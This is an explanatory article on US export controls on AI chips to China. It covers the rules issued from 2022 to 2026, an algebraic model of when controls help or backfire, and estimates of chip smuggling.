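# When Export Controls on AI Chips Work and When They Backfire

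## What the controls restrict and how they changed from 2022 to 2026

Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips, which are built for the parallel arithmetic used in artificial intelligence, and of the machines that make them. The Netherlands and Japan, home to several of the most important makers of these machines, have added narrower limits. These restrictions fall under export control law, an older body of rules that requires companies to get a government's permission before sending sensitive goods abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, issues the American rules.

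Export controls on AI chips can slow China's AI development or strengthen its chip industry. If progress in AI depends heavily on computing power (the amount of calculation available to train, test and run AI systems) and China needs fifteen years to make comparable chips, then every chip the United States withholds sets Chinese developers back during the years when it matters. But if Chinese developers manage nearly as well with fewer chips, and Chinese buyers cut off from Nvidia, the American company that dominates the market, order from Huawei, its main Chinese competitor, then the controls reduce American firms' sales and help pay for a Chinese industry that Washington cannot shut down. Beliefs like these, on which the policy's success depends, are its race assumptions.

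### How an AI chip is made

Nvidia and AMD, both American, design most of the AI chips sold outside China, using design software that also comes largely from American firms. Neither company owns a factory for these chips, so each sends its designs to a foundry, a manufacturer that makes chips for others. For the most advanced chips, the foundry is nearly always Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

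The foundry builds up the circuit on a disc of silicon, layer by layer. It coats the disc with a light-sensitive film, a lithography machine projects the pattern of one layer onto the film, and other machines etch the pattern into the surface and lay down new material. The cycle repeats dozens of times. Lithography largely determines how small the features can be. Smaller features let a designer fit more transistors on a chip and run each on less power. The finest patterns call for extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes machines that print with it. The Dutch government has never allowed ASML to ship one to China. Chinese foundries instead use older deep ultraviolet machines and expose the same layer several times to get a finer pattern, which takes longer and spoils more chips. Most of the other tools come from Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United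 States and from Tokyo Electron in Japan.

A fast processor is of little use if data reaches it slowly, so AI chips carry high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips that sit beside the processor in one package. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make nearly all of it. A company that runs short of HBM cannot finish its AI chips, even if its foundry makes enough processors.

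So few firms hold these positions because entry is so difficult. A leading factory costs tens of billions of dollars, and the necessary expertise belongs to companies and suppliers that have worked together for decades. ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, for example, depend on mirrors from Germany and a light source developed in California. No country, including the United States, has the whole supply chain at home. But almost every stage uses American tools, software or components, and U.S. export controls rely on this.

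### The legal instruments

The basic control is a licence requirement. BIS keeps a numbered list of controlled goods, which includes advanced AI chips as entry 3A090, and anyone who wants to send a listed good to a restricted destination must apply for permission. The rules for AI chips are strictest for Macau and for a set of countries under American arms embargoes, labelled Country Group D:5 in the regulations, which includes China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

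How hard it is to get a licence depends on the review policy. Under a presumption of denial, BIS refuses a licence unless the applicant shows why its case is an exception, so few companies apply. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its merits, so the government can tighten or loosen sales considerably without changing the rules. This makes the policy harder for outsiders to understand.

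The Entity List applies to named companies, institutes and people rather than to particular products, and exporters need a licence to supply anyone on it. Huawei has been listed since 2019. Listed firms can try to get round the restriction by buying through subsidiaries, so in September 2025 BIS issued its Affiliates Rule, which extended the limits to any company that listed firms own by at least 50 percent (BIS, 2025). BIS suspended the rule that November, during a trade truce with Beijing. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

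Most AI chips reach customers without entering the United States, so Washington relies on the foreign direct product rule to control them. The rule gives BIS authority over a good made abroad if the good, or the essential equipment of the plant that made it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. Every advanced foundry uses American tools, so a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan for a Chinese customer can need an American licence.

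To decide which chips are powerful enough to restrict, BIS uses a measure named total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

A chip's total processing performance (TPP) is 2 × MacTOPS × bit length. MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations, in trillions per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, and the factor of 2 counts the multiplication and the addition separately. Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number, so a chip that does twice as many operations on numbers half as long gets the same TPP. Nvidia's H200 performs about 495 trillion of these operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 495 × 16, or about 15,800. Since 2023, the main threshold for requiring a licence has been 4,800.

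TPP leaves out how fast a chip can fetch data from memory, which often matters more than raw arithmetic when a company runs a finished model for its users. Two chips with equal TPP can therefore perform quite differently when running the same model.

### From the first rules to the AI Diffusion Rule

BIS released the first rules on 7 October 2022. They required licences, with a presumption of denial, for AI chips that exceeded thresholds for both calculation speed and the speed of data transfer between chips. They also restricted chipmaking tools for Chinese factories that produce advanced chips, and limited the help that American citizens could give those factories. Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which calculated as fast as its restricted chips but transferred data at speeds just below the second threshold.

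BIS closed that route a year later with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), released on 17 October and in force a month later. The rule dropped the connection threshold and relied on TPP together with performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip. The density test stops a maker from splitting one restricted processor into several small ones that each pass. The rule also extended licence requirements to some 40 countries from which chips might travel on to China and, anywhere in the world, to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. A companion rule, BIS's *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), revised the limits on chipmaking tools.

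The December 2024 package aimed further up the supply chain. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted more chipmaking tools and, for the first time, high-bandwidth memory sold separately from the chip it serves. New foreign direct product rules extended American authority to tools made in other countries. The BIS abstract gives the purpose as "to impair the capability to produce" advanced chips. The October 2022 rules had the same goal, but the memory controls covered a part that China's AI chipmakers could not yet make well at home.

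Two more rules followed in the last days of the Biden administration. The larger was the AI Diffusion Rule, published on 15 January 2025 as BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). Earlier rules had singled out China and countries that might pass chips on to it, but this one would have required licences worldwide and sorted countries into tiers. Close allies could buy with few limits, arms-embargoed countries could not buy at all, and most other countries faced caps on how much computing power they could import. The rule also controlled the weights (the numerical parameters learned in training) of the most capable models whose developers keep those weights private. According to *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, a client note by the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the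 rule and until January 2026 for the rest.

In May 2025, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule and would write a replacement. The replacement took eighteen months, during which the old text remained in the regulations and exporters were unsure which earlier restrictions still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS had to confirm that its 2023 licence requirement still covered the overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explained in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026).

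The second January rule, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), remained in force. It targets Chinese companies that cannot buy AI chips but might design their own and order them from a foreign foundry through a front company. Foundries and packaging firms must presume that an advanced processor is a restricted AI chip unless they have good evidence otherwise, such as a trusted designer behind the order.

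### The H200 rule of January 2026

Nvidia's H200 exceeds the 2023 threshold more than threefold, and for two years Chinese buyers had almost no chance of a licence for it. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved its sale to China. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from 15 January, changed the regulations to match. It moved applications to export a chip from the United States to a user in China or Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review if the chip's TPP is below 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 and AMD's MI325X meet both limits. Nvidia's next generation, Blackwell, does not, as its B200 has a TPP of around 40,000.

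The exporter must certify that American customers will wait no longer for their own orders and that no foundry capacity will shift away from them. It must collect the Chinese customer's procedures for checking who uses the chips, along with a list of the intended remote users in China and several other countries, and confirm that none of them are military users. Before the chips leave the United States, an independent laboratory headquartered there, with no financial stake in the deal, must test at least a representative sample of each batch on American territory.

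The policy also caps volume. Total exports of a given chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of what the seller has shipped to customers in the United States, counted in TPP from the chip's first commercial shipment. If American customers had bought a million H200s, up to 500,000 could go to China, and each new American purchase would raise the limit. Each product has its own cap, so H200s and MI325Xs are counted separately. BIS expected the new policy to bring it about 100 more licence applications a year.

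The 25 percent charge on these sales comes from a different document, the White House's proclamation of 14 January 2026, *Adjusting Imports of Semiconductors, Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment, and Their Derivative Products* (2026). The tariff applies to a short list of advanced chips that enter the United States but are not intended for use there, according to the law firm White & Case's *President Trump orders narrowly targeted 25% Section 232 tariff* (2026). TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, and the January policy covers only exports from the United States after testing there, so the tariff is due when chips bound for China enter the country for testing.

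The relaxed review covers users located in China, but licence applications for a Chinese company's data centre abroad, such as in Malaysia, still face a presumption of denial. An H200 is therefore easier to license for a Chinese company's data centre in Hangzhou than for one it owns in Johor.

Critics in Congress question how strict the conditions are in practice. *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* (Straits Times, 2026) reports a House committee's summary of testimony by Nvidia's top lawyer. According to the summary, the Commerce Department showed Nvidia its proposed conditions in early 2026, and Nvidia passed back edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, two of the intended customers. It is unclear whether the department adopted any of the edits. The committee has also counted approvals for nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips up to May 2026, though approved chips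 have not necessarily shipped.

### The remote access rule of November 2026

A Chinese company that cannot import a chip can still use one through remote access, which means renting time on chips in a data centre abroad over a network, so that nothing physical crosses China's border. The October 2023 rule required a licence for chips shipped to a third country "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but left unclear whether renting counted. WilmerHale reports in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS had earlier advised cloud providers that its regulations did not cover supplying computing capacity, since the provider ships nothing to the user. Chinese firms therefore rented chips abroad, especially in Southeast Asia.

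BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) changed this. It requires a licence to ship advanced AI chips anywhere in the world if the supplier knows that they are going to a data centre that provides a significant volume of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another arms-embargoed country. BIS will review applications case by case. BIS filed the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication three days later. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding while the public comments. The rule uses "Super Intelligence" where earlier rules used "artificial intelligence", after an executive order that changed the term.

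"Significant" means more than 12 million in aggregate TPP, or about 760 H200 chips at 15,800 each. TechCrunch put the number at 750, according to The Vanguard USA (2026). This threshold is low, since companies that train leading models use tens of thousands of such chips. Capacity is counted together across linked data centres, so an operator cannot avoid the threshold by spreading a customer over several buildings. Morrison Foerster, in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), describes linked data centres as facilities networked to share resources and balance workloads as a unified whole.

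The rule also applies to chips that are already installed. If a data centre in Malaysia bought its chips for local customers and later starts renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold, its owner or operator needs a licence. Suppliers must ask data centres who owns their customers, and a refusal to answer is a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping, according to *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (National Law Review, 2026). The only exemption is for commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products in an online shop or posts in a social media feed. It could be awkward to apply because Alibaba and ByteDance run such systems and also build advanced AI models.

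Shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, whoever the customer is, because BIS sees a high risk that chips sent there will be passed on to China. Companies with American headquarters are exempt if the exporter files reports. *Controls In The Cloud* (Holland & Knight, 2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates as a destination that needs a licence, with an exception for preapproved parties. The rule gives foundries fewer ways to clear an order from an unfamiliar chip designer, and it formally repeals the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights.

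The rule's legal basis is less settled than its text suggests. BIS maintains that the 2023 wording already covered some rentals. If so, companies that believed they were acting lawfully may have been in breach for three years. The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) is openly sarcastic about BIS's claim, and Morrison Foerster calls several of the rule's assertions about past deals contestable. WilmerHale points out that BIS had lobbied for a new law, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it believed it lacked the authority it now claims.

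The November text was still in force in early December 2026, when Dechert advised lenders and data centre owners on it in *New AI Export Controls* (2026), a client note of 2 December. Chips already in transit on 19 November may arrive under the old terms until 21 December. Public comments close on 19 January 2027. Data centres that were already serving Chinese customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. Nobody yet knows how many licences BIS will grant. Operators in Southeast Asia expect few, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Mint carried as *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*, and those who neither get a licence nor drop their Chinese customers risk fines, prosecution or a place on a trade blacklist.

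### What officials say the controls are for

Officials have given several reasons for all this, and a rule can succeed by one and fail by another.

The oldest aim is military. In a release on its revisions to the 2023 rules, BIS described the aim as limiting China's ability to buy or make advanced chips "critical for military advantage". The November 2026 rule gives the same aim in more detail, listing weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the activities that advanced models could support. The controls achieve this aim if the systems that China's armed forces and intelligence services get are worse or arrive later. A general shortage of chips in China is weak evidence of that, because many military uses need few chips and a government can send the ones it has to its army first.

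Keeping a lead is a broader goal. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on competition with China, welcomed the November rule because it would "help protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). By this standard, the controls can work even if China improves every year, so long as the best American systems stay far enough ahead for the lead to be useful. Civilian chips count as much as military ones because both provide computing power for the same models.

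The Trump administration has added a commercial aim. When it announced the November rule, BIS (2026) committed the United States to "promoting the global adoption of American technology for legitimate commercial purposes". The reasoning is that countries and companies that build on American chips will keep buying them, and that the revenue will pay for the next generation. By this standard, the United States loses when it misses a sale, even to a Chinese buyer, or when a market passes to Huawei.

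Selling an H200 to a cloud company in Hangzhou serves the commercial aim and probably reduces the American lead slightly. Whether it matters to the military aim depends on who rents the chip. In January 2026 BIS justified selling such chips by the need to maintain American technological superiority, which is very close to the reason officials had given for withholding them. The goal had hardly changed, but the view of the technology race behind it had.

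### The race assumptions

Six assumptions do most of the work in the dispute.

- How far the controls widen the compute gap, the ratio between the computing power available to the leader and to the rival. Smuggling and remote access narrow it, and so do licensed sales.
- How far computing power limits progress in AI. If clever methods can stand in for chips, a large compute gap may produce only a small lead, meaning the time the rival needs to match the leader's best current systems.
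- How fast China approaches self-sufficiency, the ability to make the chips and tools it needs without restricted foreign supplies, and whether the controls hurry it along. China was already spending heavily on this before 2022. The dispute is over how much the controls added.
- Whether a lead lasts. AI that helps to build better AI could let the leader pull away, while published research and copied techniques could let the follower close in within months. A follower under pressure may also change how it behaves, for instance by taking more risks with safety.
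- When the critical period falls, the years in which having the better or more widely used AI matters most for national power. A five-year delay to China's chip industry is worth a great deal if those years come before 2030. If they come in the 2040s, a stronger Chinese industry may be the more important result.
- How Beijing responds. China refines most of the world's rare earths, which chipmakers and arms manufacturers need, and it can withhold them. It can also refuse to talk about the dangers of AI with a government that is trying to hold it back, or it may decide that the controls are something worth bargaining over.

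## A simple model of when controls help and when they backfire

Simple algebra shows how several of these assumptions interact. A chip control reduces China's computing power at first, but may increase it later if it leads China to invest more in its own chip industry. Whether the control helps the United States overall depends on how much computing power China loses, how fast it makes up the loss, and when the critical period falls.

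The model below compares how much computing power a rival adds each year with and without controls. Its numbers are round figures chosen to keep the arithmetic simple, not estimates of China's real supply.

### The two supply paths

Suppose that without controls the rival adds A units of computing power in the starting year, and that this yearly supply then multiplies by G every year. After t years it is:

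supply without controls = A·G^t

If A is the equivalent of one million H200 chips and G is 2, the rival adds two million the next year and four million the year after. G covers everything that makes supply grow, including bigger budgets and better chips, both imported and domestic.

Controls remove part of this supply at once and leave a share, s. What remains then grows by its own yearly factor, H:

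supply with controls = s·A·H^t

With s at one quarter, the rival starts from 250,000 chips instead of a million. Most of its supply now comes from its own factories, and the rest is whatever it can still buy or smuggle.

H is not necessarily smaller than G, even though the rival has lost its best suppliers, because a ban on imports gives the rival's own chipmakers customers they could not otherwise win. A Chinese cloud company that can choose freely will usually buy the better foreign chip, so Huawei loses the order, the revenue and the chance to improve its software with a demanding user. Once the foreign chip is unavailable, Huawei gets all three, and Beijing has a stronger reason to subsidise it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that buyers at first look for ways around the controls, such as smuggling, but that over the longer term the controls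 create "even stronger economic incentives to build a supply chain free of U.S. involvement".

How much this raises H is disputed. According to *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the controls have worked reasonably well but seem to have made China redouble its investment in chips. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) accepts that the incentive exists but puts Chinese self-sufficiency "years if not decades away". Both can be right, because a strong incentive raises H only if engineers can build what the money is for.

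If H is larger than G, the controlled path starts lower and climbs faster, so at some point the two meet. Setting them equal gives:

s·A·H^t = A·G^t

A cancels, so the meeting point does not depend on how large the rival's supply was to begin with. Dividing both sides by G^t and by s leaves (H/G)^t = 1/s, and taking logarithms gives the crossover date:

t* = ln(1/s) / ln(H/G)

The numerator measures the initial loss, and the denominator measures how fast the rival makes it up. Before t*, the controls reduce the rival's yearly supply of computing power. After t*, that supply is larger than it would have been without them.

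### Working the numbers

If s = 1/4, G = 2 and H = 2.6, then H/G is 1.3, so each year the rival gains 30 percent on the path it would otherwise have followed. The crossover comes after ln 4 / ln 1.3, or about 5.3 years.

Now suppose the United States and its allies also deny chipmaking tools to the rival. The rival's factories have the same orders and subsidies but cannot expand as quickly, so H is only 2.2. H/G falls to 1.1, and the crossover comes after about 14.5 years. If the tool controls keep H at 2 or below, the two paths never cross.

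The table gives the rival's yearly supply under controls as a percentage of what it would have had without them.

| Years after the controls begin | H = 2.6 | H = 2.2 | H = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 2 | 42 | 30 | 25 |
| 4 | 71 | 37 | 25 |
| 6 | 121 | 44 | 25 |
| 10 | 345 | 65 | 25 |
| 15 | 1,280 | 104 | 25 |

The 1,280 percent figure assumes that a 30 percent yearly advantage lasts for fifteen years, and no industry grows like that. The rival would run short of money, electricity or customers long before then. The model is more trustworthy for the first several years than for later ones, so a crossover is easier to believe when it comes early.

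Chips last for several years, so a developer's resources in any year include chips it bought earlier. The crossover comes later when we count all the supply since the controls began. The total after t years is A(G^t − 1)/ln G without controls and sA(H^t − 1)/ln H with them. With H = 2.6 the totals become equal after about 6.5 years, and with H = 2.2 after about 16. The stock of working chips excludes those that have worn out, so its crossover falls between the yearly and cumulative dates.

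### What moves the crossover most

The crossover depends far more on H/G than on s. In the first example, lowering s by 8 percent, from 0.25 to 0.23, moves the crossover from 5.3 years to 5.6. Lowering H by the same proportion instead, from 2.6 to 2.4, moves it from 5.3 years to 7.6. Even a much harsher ban that halves s to one eighth adds only about 2.6 years, because the rival makes up the loss at a compounding rate.

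This makes the policy hard to judge, because H/G is also the hardest number to observe. Customs records and company accounts give some idea of s, but G describes a world without the controls. An analyst who sees Huawei's output doubling every year cannot tell from that alone whether it would have grown half as much or just as much without them.

A government cannot choose s and H separately, either. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) summarises a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls speed up the rival's own innovation, while very lenient ones let it keep evading them. In that model, the best results come from calibrated enforcement at a cost that regulated companies can manage. The simple model can produce a similar pattern if the strict control above (s = 1/4, H = 2.6) is compared with a milder one that leaves the rival half its supply and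 so provokes less investment (s = 1/2, H = 2.2). The strict control leaves the rival with less computing power for about the first four years. After that, the rival has less under the milder control, which also delays the crossover from 5.3 years to 7.3.

Which of the two is better therefore depends on when the computing power matters. Whether controls are a good idea at all is a separate question.

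### Chip controls act sooner than tool controls

So far the model has treated every control as taking effect immediately. Controls on finished chips come fairly close. A company needs perhaps six to twelve months to buy and install a large cluster of chips, and another six to eighteen to train and refine an AI model on it. A ban on chips therefore affects new AI systems within one to two years, and sooner if the company only wants the chips to run existing models for its users.

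Controls on tools work more slowly, because a factory keeps the machines it already has and runs into the shortage when it tries to expand or print finer patterns. China's largest foundry, SMIC, has had no access to extreme ultraviolet machines since 2019, and by 2023 this was clearly holding it back. On a similar timetable, tool controls imposed in 2025 would begin to limit chip production in the late 2020s and AI systems a year or two later, around 2030. Controls on high-bandwidth memory and chip design software probably fall somewhere between the two.

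Delaying the tool controls makes the crossover come much sooner. Suppose a chip ban takes effect at once and pushes H to 2.6, while the tool controls that bring H down to 2.2 take hold only after four years. By then the rival has climbed back from 25 to 71 percent of the supply it would have had. It needs 3.5 more years to close the rest of the gap, so the crossover comes after 7.5 years, compared with 14.5 if there were no delay. With a two-year delay, it comes after 11 years.

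Chip controls without tool controls delay a rival for a few years and may then backfire. Tool controls alone do little for the first few years, but their effect can last well into the 2030s if the rival cannot develop its own lithography machines. A government that wants both effects has good reason to restrict tools before chips, or at the same time, because the crossover comes sooner with each year that the rival's chipmakers have a protected home market and can still buy foreign machines.

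### When nobody knows the critical period

The date of the critical period is also uncertain, and forecasts differ by many years. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (January 2025), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, predicted that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. Many leaders of the top AI companies believe that progress will continue to follow computing power. If they are right, superintelligence (AI that surpasses people in every field) could be three to five years away, according to Adam Segal of the Council on Foreign Relations in *The AI Balance of Power*. AI researcher Nathan Lambert adds a few years to executives' forecasts because of their incentives, and arrives at 2030 or a little later, as he explained in a February 2025 Lex Fridman Podcast interview (*Transcript for DeepSeek, China, OpenAI, NVIDIA,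 xAI, TSMC, Stargate, and AI Megaclusters*). According to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026), there is no clear path to superintelligence.

A policymaker can still reason with probabilities. Let p be the chance that the critical period comes before the crossover. If an early advantage would do as much good as a later disadvantage would do harm, the controls help when p is more than one half. If the later disadvantage would do twice as much harm, p has to be more than two thirds.

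That rule depends only on whether the critical period falls before or after the crossover, but the size of the effect also matters. Suppose there is a 60 percent chance that the critical period comes in year 3 and a 40 percent chance that it comes in year 15. With H = 2.6, the controls will probably help, so a government following the rule would keep them. But the rival would have 55 percent of its normal supply in year 3 and nearly thirteen times its normal supply in year 15. A government that weighed these sizes would drop the controls. With H = 2.2, the rival would have 33 percent in year 3 and 104 percent in year 15, and the controls look worthwhile by either standard.

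The second way of counting can be made exact by assuming that each doubling of the compute gap is worth the same amount. The benefit of the controls in year t is then proportional to ln(1/s) − t·ln(H/G), which falls linearly over time and reaches zero at the crossover, t*. The controls therefore help on average when the mean date of the critical period is earlier than t*. In the example the mean is 7.8 years, so the controls help on average if t* is 14.5 years but not if it is 5.3 years.

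Lifting the controls shortly before the crossover would return the sales to American firms, but the rival would keep the factories and software it had built and the engineers it had trained while the controls were in place. It would then have imports as well as a stronger industry of its own.

### Where the main positions fall

Amodei's case depends on an early critical period. He expects AI of the kind he describes to need millions of chips and at least tens of billions of dollars. American companies will have the chips, but China may not. If China gets them, both countries will have extremely capable AI, and he worries that China could devote more of it to its armed forces. If it doesn't, the United States and its allies will lead, at least for a while. That lead might last, because AI systems can help build better ones.

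The years 2026 and 2027 are roughly three to five years after October 2022, which is before the crossover even with H = 2.6. But by year 5 the controlled supply is back to 93 percent of normal, so controls that provoked such fast growth would achieve little at the time Amodei has in mind. His argument depends on a slower recovery, which he expects, writing that Chinese chips will not compete with American ones any time soon. It also depends on the date being about right. If the decisive systems arrive seven years after the first rules instead, the rival has 157 percent of its normal supply with H = 2.6 and 49 percent with H = 2.2.

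Dylan Patel, who founded the chip research firm SemiAnalysis and was interviewed alongside Lambert, thinks that if AI changes little over the next five to ten years, the controls are "absolutely guaranteeing that China will win long-term". He accepts the logic of the controls because he expects large changes sooner. He thinks only computing power can give the United States a sizeable advantage, since China has plenty of engineers and builds power stations much faster.

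Lambert points out that controls also take revenue from Nvidia and TSMC, which pay for each new generation of chips partly out of sales of the last. The basic model leaves this out. If China eventually makes more chips than anyone else and sells them cheaply around the world, the American side may grow more slowly, which would shrink the compute gap sooner. In the model, if lost sales cut the leader's growth by 2 percent a year, the gap returns to its original size after 4.9 years rather than 5.3 with H = 2.6, and after 12 rather than 14.5 with H = 2.2.

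The evidence for such a slowdown is weak so far, at least among toolmakers. Patel's own firm found that customers outside China made up for the lost sales within a few quarters, and that the first 24 months of controls were among the best ever for American suppliers of chipmaking equipment. In *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) cites this finding against the suppliers' argument that controls threaten their business and some politicians' claim that these companies face a "death spiral". Nvidia's position is harder to judge, ICLE notes, because some of the rules that reduced its sales also hurt its Chinese competitors.

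Some critics doubt that export controls can work on any timeline. If advanced AI comes within a few years, they say, nobody can build new factories and power plants in time to affect it, so governments have already settled who will have the chips. If AI develops slowly, the countries that use it widely will gain, and useful models will spread long before a difference in growth becomes decisive. Chips also go wherever they earn the most, so a ban makes them much more expensive to get but doesn't fully block them.

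Defenders answer that most of the plausible dates lie between these two cases. They think China may well catch up in chipmaking after 2035 but probably not before, and that chip controls already constrain it in the meantime. They also think that having more chips lets a country use more AI. With equally good models and ten times the computing power, the United States could run ten times as many AI agents. A control can also help even if it is partly evaded. Russia still sells its oil under sanctions, but in 2024 and 2025 it had to accept roughly 15 to 20 dollars a barrel less than the international price. Their answer is stronger for chip controls than for tool controls. If the decisive systems arrive in 2029, a tool control that first affects AI in 2030 comes too late.

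In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* (February 2025), Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, proposed letting Chinese companies buy the best Nvidia chips and letting Huawei have its own chips made at TSMC, while closing the loopholes in the ban on chipmaking tools. Huawei would then lose the protected market that helps it compete with Nvidia, and Chinese foundries would fall further behind. His main reason is that China's dependence on TSMC helps deter a war over Taiwan, since destroying the company's factories would hurt China too, and the chip ban weakens that deterrent.

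Under this proposal, the rival's total supply, made up of imports and home production, stays close to A·G^t because the rival can buy what it needs. The policy therefore gives up the early advantage on which Amodei's argument depends, and Thompson admits that it would "unleash China in terms of AI". In return, the United States gains a stronger position later. Suppose home production begins at a quarter of the total and, short of both tools and customers, grows by a factor of 1.8 a year while total supply doubles. After five years it makes up only 15 percent of the total. If the United States then stopped selling chips, the rival would drop to 15 percent of its normal supply instead of 25. The main danger, which Thompson concedes, is that a stricter tool ban could lead China to develop its own machines. Home production would then eventually speed up, and the later threat to stop sales would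 lose its force.

Brookings, writing in February 2026 about the decision to license the H200, started from assumptions opposite to Amodei's. It argued that scaling seemed to have stalled, language models were becoming commodities, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Zhipu were producing good models despite the controls, Zhipu on domestic chips. Strict controls would then mostly hand the high end of the world's largest chip market to Chinese suppliers. A blockade might have made sense if superintelligence had been only a few years away and had needed chips that only the United States could supply.

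The claim about scaling looks weaker now, since new models made large gains later in 2026. Brookings's argument requires both a late critical period and controls that greatly speed up the growth of China's chip industry, and the second is harder to establish. If the controls do not speed up that growth, there is no crossover, and the case for loosening them rests only on lost sales.

### What the model leaves out

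Evasion raises s, because chips that a Chinese company smuggles in or rents abroad count towards its supply. Amodei thinks this has limits, because hiding ten or a hundred billion dollars of trade is much harder than hiding one billion. Evasion may also lower H, since a company that can still get Nvidia chips has less reason to settle for Huawei's. Closing a loophole, as the November 2026 rule on remote access tries to do, therefore widens the gap at first but may bring the crossover closer.

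The model counts chips but ignores how efficiently developers use them. Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argues that scarcity has led Chinese engineers to use computing power more efficiently. According to ICLE, for example, DeepSeek dedicated 20 of the 132 processing units on each of its H800 chips to managing communication between chips, to get around the slow connections that the first rules had imposed. If shortages lead the rival to get 50 percent more useful work from its chips, the crossover in the first example falls from 5.3 years to 3.7. Amodei, however, thinks DeepSeek's gains were in line with the industry's normal progress and that the controls were not the main reason for them, and he expects American companies to adopt the same methods. Engineers who spend their time saving chips also have less time for other research.

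The model also leaves out retaliation. Beijing can withhold materials, and the controls may change how it thinks about Taiwan. Thompson worries that China would act sooner if it saw the United States approaching military uses of AI that China was shut out of. A count of chips doesn't include these risks. A control could delay China's AI for a decade and still be a mistake if it made a war more likely.

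Finally, the model assumes that computing power turns directly into national power. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Jake Sullivan, who was President Biden's national security adviser, and Tal Feldman identify other assumptions that people tend to leave unstated. These include whether breakthroughs will be easy to copy, and whether China is racing for the most advanced systems or concentrating on putting AI to wide use. If superintelligence is within reach and hard to copy, and China is racing for it, Sullivan and Feldman would tighten controls at every layer of the supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", as Brookings reports. If breakthroughs are easy to copy, a large compute gap may give the leader only a few months before someone else has the same model.

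A rival that has copied a model still needs chips to run it. Patel expects the most capable systems to cost so much per task at first that no country will be able to use them everywhere at once. A country with more chips could use these systems in more places, if its companies and armed forces were ready to do so.

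## Smuggled chips and computing power rented abroad

In the model above, leakage raises s, the share of its normal computing power that China keeps once the controls begin. Smuggling chips into China breaches the controls, but renting chips in data centres abroad was generally legal until November 2026.

Suppose leakage raises s from 1/4 to 3/8. If nothing else changed, the crossover would come after 3.7 years instead of 5.3. But leakage may also slow the growth of China's own supply. If H falls from 2.6 to 2.4, the crossover comes after about 5.4 years. China then has more computing power for the first five years than it would without leakage, and less afterwards. Leakage reduces both the early benefit of the controls and the later harm when they backfire, so it does the most damage if the critical period comes early.

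Washington can later cut off access to chips rented abroad, but smuggled chips keep working until they wear out.

### How many chips smugglers have moved

Customs records don't capture smuggled chips, so analysts extrapolate from the cases that come to light. The first widely used estimate came from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. The researchers ran a simulation that drew thousands of random combinations of how many front companies were operating and how much each one ordered, basing the inputs on press reports where they could. As a rough check, they searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The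 stock sellers claimed to have implied about 100,000 H100s, but the researchers thought these data were probably unreliable.

The median estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 10 percent of the computing power China acquired that year for training models. The estimates range from 1 percent, which would be a nuisance, to 40 percent, which would be a serious failure of the policy.

*Diversion and resale* (2026), a later study by the research group Epoch AI, estimates that a median of 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled by the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. H100-equivalents are the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would do the same amount of arithmetic. The H200 does arithmetic at the same rate as the H100 and differs mainly in its memory. The median would be roughly a third of all the computing power located in China.

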